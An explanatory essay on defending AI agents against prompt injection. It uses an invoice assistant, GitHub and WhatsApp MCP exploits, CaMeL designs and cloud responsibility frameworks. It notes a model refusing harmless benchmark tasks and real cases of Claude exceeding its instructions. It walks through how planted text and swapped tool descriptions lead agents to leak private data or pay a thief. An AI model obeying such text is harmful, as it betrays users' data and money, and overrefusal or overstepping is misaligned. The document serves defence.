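However well a developer trains a model, the model's requests go to a service that can refuse them. For the joinery firm, that service is the bank. Money leaves the account only if the bank sends it, so a limit there applies whether the bad request came from white text on an invoice, a model's mistake, a hijacked gateway or someone who stole the manager's password. To enforce the limit, the bank only needs to compare the account number and amount with a rule, as it did for human customers before agents existed.

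A limit at the service also keeps working when the model changes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists "overreliance on the LLM" among the threats specific to MCP, meaning that developers build overly permissive tools because they expect the model to use them properly. Attackers can deceive the model, and a deployer can replace it with a weaker one that lacks the same safeguards. The joinery firm's software vendor could switch to a cheaper model without the bank knowing, and a £5,000 limit at the bank would still apply.

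Some requests are suspicious enough that a service can refuse them based on their content alone. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, runs a tool server for agents. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that this server would scan calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys, and block any call that contained one unless the user overrode the block. Hardly anyone wants to publish an access key, so the check works without seeing the conversation that led to the call. GitHub adds that the check will not stop leaks of other data. A salary, for example, is hard to detect because it looks like any other number.

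### What a permission token permits

Most limits at this layer depend on tokens. If the joinery firm's bank uses MCP's authorisation rules, a payment involves these steps:

1. The manager logs in and agrees to what the assistant is asking for, and the bank's authorisation server issues a token with a scope, which defines what the holder may do, such as read balances or send payments.
2. The host attaches the token to each request. The model has no need to receive it.
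3. The bank's tool server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request.
4. The tool server calls the bank's payment system with a separate credential, and the payment system can apply its own limits.

The separate credential in the last step helps investigators. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, if the tool server forwarded the assistant's token instead, the payment system's records could show the request as coming from the wrong program.

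A system can limit an agent by hiding a tool from it or by refusing its call. According to GitHub (2026), its tool server checks the scope of an older "classic" token at startup and hides any tool the token does not cover. With newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's underlying service refuses calls that exceed the token's permissions. Hiding tools saves the model from pointless attempts, but the refusal is the real safeguard because it also stops an agent that reaches the service through another tool server.

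When GitHub (2025) introduced OAuth logins for its server, it described them as more secure than personal access tokens, partly because the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party, is older than MCP. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the operator's billing records because it stored usage statistics there. A customer who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler's own permission let it overwrite the bills.

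In the invoice case, the assistant is the deputy. The bank would refuse if the thief himself asked it to pay him from the firm's account, so he gets the assistant to ask. The assistant's request carries the firm's token and passes every check in the list above.

If the token allows payments of any size to any account, the bank sends all eleven payments to the thief, and only the balance limits the loss.

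Now suppose the token allows payments only to the firm's ten suppliers, whose accounts the manager registered with the bank herself, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a month in total. The white text still deceives the model, which submits eleven payments to the thief's account, and the bank refuses them all. The real suppliers go unpaid until somebody notices, but this costs the firm much less than the theft would have.

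The list of payees provides most of the protection here, because with only the monthly cap the thief could still get up to £20,000. The list also has to be outside the assistant's control, or the assistant could be tricked into adding the thief first.

Under this arrangement, the manager has to log in at the bank and add the account whenever the firm finds a new timber merchant, which might happen twice a month. A wholesaler that deals with new suppliers every day would be tempted, for sensible commercial reasons, to issue the broad token instead.

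The compiler's operator could have solved the problem more neatly by opening each file with the permissions of the customer who named it. An agent's host can't easily match each request to a person's permissions in this way, because it has no reliable record of whether the manager's sentence or the thief's produced a given payment request.

### GitHub: one token for public and private work

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a confused deputy of this kind on GitHub. For the demonstration, the security company set up a user with several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could post a bug report. An attacker posted a report containing planted instructions. When the user asked an agent (Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application) to look at the open reports, the agent followed the planted instructions, collected information from the private repositories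 and published it in the public one. The published material included details of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

The NSA attributes the leak to blanket access, which allowed "malicious or compromised tools" to copy private content into public places. Blanket access did enable the leak, but the tools were apparently neither malicious nor compromised. Invariant Labs says the attack works even with fully trusted tools, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that it did not depend on a bug in the server. Inspecting GitHub's server would therefore have found nothing to fix.

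The user could have prevented the leak most easily by using a token that covered only the public repository. Claude Desktop also asks users to confirm each call by default, although Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The host's vendor could have enforced a rule, proposed by Invariant Labs, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules.

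Invariant Labs also argues that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing its server. This seems slightly too strong, because the agent both read the private material and posted it publicly through GitHub. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced an optional lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories from the agent if the person who wrote it lacks permission to change the code there. This mode would have kept the attacker's report in the demonstration from reaching the agent. But many projects want bug reports from strangers, and an agent in lockdown mode can't help sort them.

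The same release added a milder measure, on by default, that removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from bug reports before the model receives them. A mail server could similarly remove white text on a white background without deleting legitimate sentences about payment. The thief would then have to put his instruction in visible text, where the office manager might read it.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw of its own. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes how, when several people shared one copy of the server, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, so a safeguard against the confused deputy problem arguably had that problem itself.

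### WhatsApp: a tool that changed after approval

In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA cites, the attacker ran one of the connected tool servers, whereas in the GitHub case he was a stranger who posted text. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) explains that the agent never had to call the malicious tool, which claimed to supply a fact of the day. The tool's description alone changed how the model used WhatsApp, and the agent then sent the user's messages out through the trusted WhatsApp server. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have stopped the attack, because the server only had to supply the tool's description.

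The host did not report that the server had replaced the harmless description the user had approved. It did ask for confirmation before sending the WhatsApp message, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen messages out of view further to the right.

The host's vendor was in the best position to prevent this. The host had received both descriptions and could have paused until the user approved the new one. It could also have displayed the whole message. The developer of the WhatsApp server could have limited the agent to saved contacts, which would have blocked the unfamiliar number. WhatsApp itself could probably have done less. The developer of one such server, lharries, says it connects to a personal account through WhatsApp Web's interface, so WhatsApp may have little to distinguish the agent's messages from the user's.

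In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted text. The attack took more effort, possibly because models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, but the agent still leaked information about the user's contacts. Checking tool descriptions for changes would not have prevented this. Restricting messages to saved contacts would have worked in both experiments, provided the attacker was not one of those contacts.

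### What registries check

A registry, the directory from which users install tool servers, could in principle keep malicious servers from reaching them. The official MCP Registry checks that whoever lists a package also controls it, by looking for a matching label inside the package. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026), the registry skipped this check for one type of package whenever the site that stored the package was limiting requests. Even when the check works, it establishes only who published a server, so an attacker can still list a malicious package of their own.

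Some directories display automated scan results. Smithery's *WhatsApp Personal Account Connector* (2025), a directory listing, carried the verdict "secure" from Invariant Labs, which had shown a few weeks earlier how a single message could hijack an agent connected to WhatsApp. A tool's code can pass a scan even when the messages the tool fetches are dangerous. Snyk's *whatsapp-mcp* (2026), an audit of a WhatsApp add-on in another directory, gave a medium-risk warning for that reason. The warning is fair, but it would apply to almost any tool that reads a mailbox, so it does little to help users choose between them.

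Digital signatures and version pinning address tampering. A valid signature shows that a package has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. Version pinning keeps the host on one chosen version until somebody decides to upgrade. These measures help if an attacker takes over an honest developer's listing. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how the registry mcp.so might leak server owners' tokens, which would let attackers insert malicious content into benign servers.

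Neither measure would have stopped the tool's description from changing in the WhatsApp demonstration. The same code produced the harmless description and the malicious one, so the version and any signature would have stayed the same. If a server runs on its operator's own computers, the operator can also change it without publishing a new package. Comparing each description with the approved one would catch that change, but not a tool that keeps its description and changes what it does.

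OX Security tested the vetting by submitting a malicious server to eleven marketplaces. Its main report says it "poisoned" nine of them with what it calls a trial balloon. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, its summary for security managers, says that the nine accepted the server "with no review" and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Neither page explains what happened at the remaining marketplace, names the nine that accepted the server or describes what the server contained.

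The test is good evidence that a stranger could get a malicious server listed in most of the places OX tried. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would have installed the server, or how soon someone would have removed it. A directory that lists everything can still be useful, as a search engine is, as long as nobody mistakes a listing for approval. OX, which sells security products, advises users to install only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. The NSA suggests that organisations use their own registry service for the servers they make available internally, but an eight-person firm would have to leave that work to its software vendor.

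### Valid requests that nobody wanted

The main limit of this approach is that a wanted payment and a manipulated one can be identical when they reach the bank. Both carry a valid token and name an account and an amount that the token allows. The dishonest bookkeeper's invoice is an example, if his company is on the supplier list.

A service can reduce this problem by allowing fewer actions, but the actions that remain are the ones its customers need. If GitHub forbade agents to publish anything after reading a private repository, it would block developers who want to release code they wrote in private. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a similar case at Supabase, the database company. Researchers showed that text planted in a customer's support ticket could lead a coding assistant to expose private tables through a tool server with direct database access. The coalition blames excessive tools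 and privileges, so narrower access would have helped. But Supabase doesn't know which tables each customer's assistant needs.

Many of the people who would have to build these limits are also volunteers. lharries released the WhatsApp server as an open-source project that users run themselves. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) records a serious flaw in a WhatsApp tool server, which may or may not be the same one. Part of that server accepted requests without a login, so attackers could send messages and steal files. OX found that many maintainers of open-source projects took weeks to respond to its reports, and the NSA warns that many popular servers no longer have maintainers. Larger companies also make mistakes. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a fault at Asana, which makes project management software, that mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations in May 2025.

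The case for setting limits is therefore stronger for services than for the tool servers in front of them. A bank that checks every payment against a token with narrow permissions protects the firm even if a volunteer's tool server checks nothing. This works only if the service offers such tokens and someone requests one. A tool server that connects to WhatsApp as one of the user's own devices, for example, can read and send messages across the whole account.

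## The view that the deployer should carry the safeguards

A bank can offer a token that allows payments to only ten suppliers, but somebody at the joinery firm has to request it and enter the ten accounts. Only the deployer knows what the agent is for, which data it handles and how serious a mistake would be. The deployer also chose the tools, so it can separate those that are dangerous together, such as a mailbox that strangers can write to and a tool that can send private files out. It can also always decide not to use the agent for payments and pay the invoices by hand.

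Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, adds an engineering reason in *Agent Safety is a Box*. People use agents because they find ways around obstacles that nobody planned for, and the same flexibility makes their behavior hard to guarantee. Training and careful instructions make an agent succeed more often, but Brooker thinks that only a limit outside the agent supports exact statements about safety. If a shop's software allows only one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose in refunds, whatever text reaches the model.

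In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment that can send data only to a gateway, which applies the deployer's policy. His sample policy permits refunds under 500, which is weaker than the rule he describes. It would allow ten refunds of 499 on the same order, because enforcing a limit of one refund per order requires the shop's records.

In *Beyond the Sandbox*, a talk at a conference for MCP developers, Verna and Valfrè (2026) argued that the check belongs at the host, "where context is richest". A tool server receives only the calls made to it, and a token that lets an agent send email lets it send anything to anyone. The host can compare a proposed email with what the agent read a minute earlier. Verna and Valfrè, whose company sells such checks, would use fixed rules for most calls and a model for ambiguous ones. They would write the rules from logs of what the agent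 does. That would help a firm that doesn't know where to start, but the agent has to run for a while before the rules exist.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is a confined environment in which the operating system lets a program access only a few folders, so a deceived coding agent can't read passwords stored elsewhere on the machine. A deployer usually adds a list of the addresses the agent may contact. Without one, an attacker can get the agent to open a web address containing stolen data, and then read the data from the web server's records. The Frontier Model Forum describes a milder defence, in which the host refuses to open addresses automatically unless they are already publicly indexed, which would block an address invented to carry one person's data.

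These limits would do little to stop the joinery firm's assistant from paying the false invoice. If the assistant can contact only the mail provider and the bank, it can't upload the mailbox to the thief's website, but it can still pay him because the payment goes through the bank.

Least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a job requires, addresses the problem more directly. For the invoice run, the host could let the assistant read mail and make payments but not send mail. For customer enquiries, it could let the assistant send mail but not access the bank. The host can enforce these limits by refusing calls to tools that aren't on the current task's list. The Frontier Model Forum considers single-task permissions that are revoked immediately afterwards promising, but warns that they are awkward for recurring tasks, which are a main reason to have an agent.

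*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how limiting an agent's authority affects task completion on AgentDojo, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict limits and by 8.6 points when the agent could ask the user. The paper also describes 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task required. For example, a rule that allows payments during an invoice run could also allow a payment to a thief.

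### The invoices in CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps text in a document from adding new steps to an agent's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the design builds on his earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work but never receives outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs it.

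For "Pay this month's invoices", the program might look like this:

```
invoices = search_mailbox("invoices since the first of the month")
for invoice in invoices:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the manager's sentence and the tool descriptions, before the assistant opens any email.
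2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the eleven invoices, which the privileged model never receives.
3. The quarantined model reads one invoice at a time and returns an account number and an amount. The white text may deceive it into returning the thief's account.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. All eleven account numbers carry a tag showing that they came from outside email.
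5. Before each payment, the interpreter checks the tags and values against the firm's policy.

The white text originally redirected all eleven payments. Here it can affect only the eleventh, because the quarantined model reads each invoice separately. If the program had given the model all the invoices at once, the white text could have changed every account number, and only the policy check would have protected the firm.

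The policy needs some thought. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that no payment may use a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source. This would block the payment to the thief, but also those to the ten honest suppliers, whose bills arrive by email too. A more workable policy would let the agent pay automatically if the account is on the firm's supplier list and the amount is below £5,000, and otherwise have it ask the manager. The ten suppliers would be paid, and the eleventh payment would wait for her answer. This improves on the bank's list of payees, which would have blocked all eleven payments.

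CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of the paths it could take, then uses a model checker, software that examines all the paths, to find any that break a rule. If an account number from an email could reach the payment tool, CaMeLoT rejects the program before the assistant searches the mailbox. It then sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which can try again, perhaps by taking the account number from the supplier list. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

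CaMeL would not catch the bookkeeper if his company is on the supplier list, and it would pay both an invoice and its reminder unless the program or the policy checked for duplicates. It is also poorly suited to tasks where a document determines the steps. If the firm's accountant emails a list of six things to do, the privileged model can't plan them because it never receives the email.

### What the guarantee costs

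In the most recent measurements, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and found that giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the team. In their demonstration, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarized the details in a written request asking a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the details to the attacker.

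Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
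|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark resembles an attack, and this partly explains its low completion rates. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

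Most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when the agent found that it needed another step. Stronger models anticipate more of these steps, so GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points with multi-CaMeL while GPT-4.1 lost about 54. But GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since in a large competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model.

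The table probably understates how many tasks CaMeL would fail to complete for the joinery firm, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any policies on data, and the firm needs such a policy to hold back the eleventh payment. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent.

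The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a flag to "rich" and change it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL does not tag the flag as depending on the balance. Anyone who can read the flag still learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built a replacement agent on a foundation with computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

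Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to fit into this design, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and page layouts it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its plan. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click it.

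In 2025, Willison quoted a related paper on design patterns for secure agents, in which the patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This seems a reasonable trade for the invoice run, since the firm wants the same few steps every month. It is much less attractive for a research assistant whose next step depends on what it has just read.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that the usual comparison exaggerates how much an agent loses by being restricted. Researchers typically compare a restricted agent that cannot ask a person for help with an unrestricted agent, even though the unrestricted agent would ask a person before most consequential actions in real products. The paper's agent, Prudentia, asks only when an action fails its policy. In tests that assumed the person would always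 approve, it reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES, the system it builds on.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be risky for the joinery firm, because if the manager endorsed the eleven invoices together, she would also endorse the white text, which she can't see.

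### Asking a person

All these designs rely on a person to decide cases the rules do not settle, so it matters how well people review requests. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

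A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made testers less likely to reject the command, but most approved it even when they were fresh.

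Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and an office manager might check more carefully when her firm's bank account is involved. Still, the results are poor enough that a deployer shouldn't count eleven clicks on "Approve" as eleven careful reviews. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

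People seem to engage more with some questions than with others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may have preferred a different approach, so the gap doesn't show that they were better at spotting danger when reviewing plans. But it does suggest asking people less often, and about something they can judge. Under the supplier-list policy, the manager would get one question about one unfamiliar account.

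The approval also has to apply to the action that follows. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that ties each authorisation to an exact request. Software outside the model computes a code from the recipient, the document version and the other details, and a separate program recomputes it before acting. If a deceived agent changes the recipient after approval, the codes differ and the action fails. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action the policy allows is what the user wanted.

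In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of a person. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but misread something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

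### Two parties called the deployer

Auto mode also shows that "deployer" can mean either the company that makes the host or the organisation that configures it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, made auto mode the default in August 2026 for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. In an organisation that uses Claude Code, an administrator can fix the mode for every employee or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its staff.

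The classifier's instructions are divided in the same way. Anthropic writes the part that explains how to interpret an action and supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block. Customers can add which websites, storage and code repositories belong to them, what else to block and which exceptions to allow. If they add nothing, the classifier treats only the code repository in which the user is working as trusted.

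This division of work also makes sense for the joinery firm. Its software vendor can build the interpreter, the sandbox and the approval screen once for all its customers. The firm can provide the list of suppliers and decide how large a payment must be to need the manager's approval. The objection that small deployers lack the skill to secure an agent is therefore a strong argument against making the firm build its own safeguards, but a much weaker one against making the vendor build them.

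The firm still bears some of the difficulty. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and update security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. Brooker's answer is software that turns a plain-language description into a formal policy. But a manager who can't read the formal version can't easily check the translation, so the vendor would also need to show her which of last month's payments the policy would have blocked.

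Another objection is that neither party can fully inspect the model or the tools. *OpenAgentFlow*, which checks actions from many agents at one point just before they take effect, correctly classified 97.62% of the cases in one benchmark and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. It does not protect against actions that bypass that point. CaMeL needs an accurate description of what each tool returns, because its privileged model has to write the program before any tool has returned a result. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to their benchmarks.

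CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted. In the WhatsApp attack, the malicious instruction was in a tool's description, so it would have reached the privileged model, the part of CaMeL that is supposed to be safe from outside text.

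## The view that duties should be divided in writing: from cloud computing to AI agents

The joinery firm is fairly safe if its software vendor builds an approval screen, its bank offers a token with limited permissions and its owner enters a list of suppliers, but much less safe if each of them assumes that another is checking for false invoices. Supporters of a written division want the parties to list their duties before anything goes wrong and name who is responsible for each. Cloud providers and their customers have worked this way for years, and several organisations have now adapted the idea to AI.

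### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software that it runs in its own data centres. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, from Amazon's cloud division, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and runs the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to look after what runs on it, including updating the operating system, securing the applications and configuring the firewall that AWS supplies.

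The customer has fewer security duties if it rents more than a bare machine. Suppose the joinery firm hired a programmer to build its invoice assistant. On a rented machine (infrastructure as a service), the firm would have to install the operating system's security updates. On a managed platform (platform as a service), the provider would install them, and Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* leaves the customer responsible for the applications and data. If the firm instead subscribed to a finished assistant (software as a service), the provider would have most of the security duties, according to Google Cloud.

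Some duties always stay with the customer. Google Cloud lists these duties as access policies and data, while Microsoft lists data, accounts, access management and endpoints (devices such as laptops). This makes sense because a provider can't know which employees should be able to read the payroll. With an agent, access management includes deciding what it may read and how much it may spend. So even a firm that buys the most finished product still makes one of the decisions that matter most when someone deceives the agent.

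Customers inherit some safeguards from AWS, such as the physical security of the data centres. Other safeguards, such as installing security updates, are "shared" in the sense that each party handles its own systems. AWS updates its infrastructure, and the customer updates its own operating system and applications. Each update is the job of only one party, so if one is missing, it is clear who should have installed it.

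This works because the provider's part and the customer's part are fairly independent. The software that runs AWS's virtual machines does the same thing whatever a customer keeps in its files. An AI model's behaviour, however, depends on the data it reads. The thief's invoice is part of the firm's data, and it changes the behaviour of a model that belongs to somebody else. A list that assigns the model to its developer and the data to the customer leaves open who has to deal with data that misleads the model.

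### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud thinks shared responsibility does too little for customers' security. Customers have to understand every service they use and all its settings, and the services keep changing. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, which is usually the customer's responsibility. It also concedes that each side's duties are hard to define during an incident, when the customer may need the provider's help to find out what happened.

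Google's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider helps with the customer's share of the security work. Google supplies ready-made configurations with its recommended protections turned on, and its security teams maintain many of them. It also has an insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz, still in preview, in which customers can show insurers data about their security when asking for a quote. Dark Reading describes shared fate as the provider accepting that shared responsibility fails in places and helping where it does.

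Google's shared fate programme shares less than its name suggests. Customers still answer for their data and access policies, and Google helps them buy insurance but doesn't share their losses. The useful part is the secure defaults. Under shared responsibility, the joinery firm's vendor could just tell the firm to restrict payments, whereas under shared fate it would deliver the assistant with payments to unfamiliar accounts switched off and a page for entering suppliers.

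Some agent products already combine the two ideas. Cloudera, a data software company, publishes a division of duties for Agent Studio, its product for building agents. By default, Agent Studio requires a login, refuses any access that nobody has explicitly permitted and sandboxes the code that users write for tools, so customers get these protections even if they never read the division.

### What the large vendors have written about AI

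Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use the application. Duties generally belong to whoever performs the task, although a provider "might choose" to let the customer adjust some controls. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because these require the least expertise. For Copilot, its own finished product, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins and safety systems.

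This division gets difficult with prompt injection. Microsoft's guidance on AI calls for a safety system that filters harmful inputs at the platform, and Microsoft has built such systems into its own services. But its general page on shared responsibility makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". The two statements are compatible if Microsoft runs the filters and the customer limits the damage from whatever gets past them. That arrangement is reasonable for a software company that builds its own agent and chooses its tools, but less so for an office that subscribes to a finished assistant and can't retrain the model or change the filter.

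Microsoft's written terms also cover less outside its own services. When an agent on Azure, its cloud platform, uses an outside tool, Microsoft says separate data processing terms apply, so a deployer with six outside tools may have six more sets of terms to read. Microsoft also publishes a responsibility model for agents, separate from its model for AI in general.

AWS had no published responsibility model for AI in May 2026, according to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Instead, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four groups by how much they can do and how closely people oversee them. AWS recommends deterministic controls outside the agent, much like Brooker's box, with stricter controls for more autonomous agents. In advice for public bodies, it also argues that agents inherit existing cloud controls and need only a few additions, such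 as content filters and a way to trace an agent's actions to a person. AWS's guidance helps a deployer decide how much protection an agent needs, but not who should supply it.

Other vendors give more responsibility to the deployer. Oracle provides controls on its platform and leaves customers to govern how agents use data and tools and when a person has to step in. OpenAI tells businesses that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This goes further than the cloud model, under which a fault in AWS's hardware remains AWS's responsibility. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence would make the joinery firm responsible for a payment that went wrong because of a defect in the model. The deployer chooses the tools and grants the permissions, which is an argument for giving it a large share of the responsibility. But suppliers have an interest in assigning more duties to their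 customers.

### CoSAI: one accountable party per component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has made the most detailed attempt at a neutral division of duties, in a framework its governing board approved on 26 May 2026. The framework is not entirely neutral, since the employers listed for its contributors and reviewers are technology companies, including Cisco, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. CoSAI wants to end a familiar argument after an incident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model's limitations.

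CoSAI starts with five layers. AI Business and Usage covers an organisation's policies and its duties under its industry's rules. AI Information covers the data that people and agents may use. AI Application is the product built around the model, AI Platform is the services that run it, and AI Model Provider covers the model's training and supply. Requirements pass down from the top layer, so a hospital's legal duties determine what it must require of its application developer, who must in turn set requirements for the platform provider.

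The framework then defines eight roles. One company can fill several of them. The right-hand column lists who might plausibly fill each role in the joinery firm's example.

| Role | Main duties | At the joinery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and test the model; document its weaknesses | The AI company behind the assistant's model |
| Model serving | Run the model securely; check inputs and outputs | The same company or a cloud provider |
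| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure; supply login and encryption services | A cloud provider |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supply and sandbox the software that lets a model plan and use tools | The maker of the framework that the vendor builds on |
| Application developer | Build guardrails, input checks and user access controls | The software vendor |
| Data provider | Check the quality and origin of data; classify it | Arguably the mail provider |
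| AI system governance | Set rules and acceptable risks; plan for incidents | The firm's owner |
| AI system user | Follow the rules; report problems | The office manager |

The central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, whoever does the work. For example, the organisation that uses an AI system is accountable for managing identities and access, even though the cloud provider does the technical work.

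CoSAI's worked example is a customer service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating its customers from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and maintaining an incident response plan.

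This improves on asking whose fault the leak was, because four teams can start work at once, each on its own part. But the example doesn't rank the failures, and two of the duties are nearly the same. If the organisation allowed the chatbot to read customers' addresses and the developer never built a control to restrict that access, each can say the other should have prevented the leak. The model provider's duty is also hard to fail, since every current model is somewhat susceptible to injection and CoSAI sets no acceptable level. The provider might meet this duty by publishing a frank description of the problem.

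In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2026) gives an example closer to the invoice case, in which a financial firm's agent negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, and the application developer is responsible for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to. The financial firm sets the business rules and decides when a person has to take part. Under this division, the joinery firm's vendor would be responsible for the check on new payees, and the joinery firm would be responsible for the supplier list.

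### Accountability that moves with autonomy

CoSAI also moves accountability as agents become more independent. It uses six levels, L0 to L5, adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | What the person does | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Does the work or starts each action | The user or the organisation |
| L2–L3 | Approves plans, or monitors the agent as it works | The application developer |
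| L4–L5 | Handles exceptions, or reviews results afterwards | The application developer and the agentic provider, jointly |

At the top levels, the organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when people intervene. For L5, CoSAI also recommends that organisations get contractual commitments from the agentic provider.

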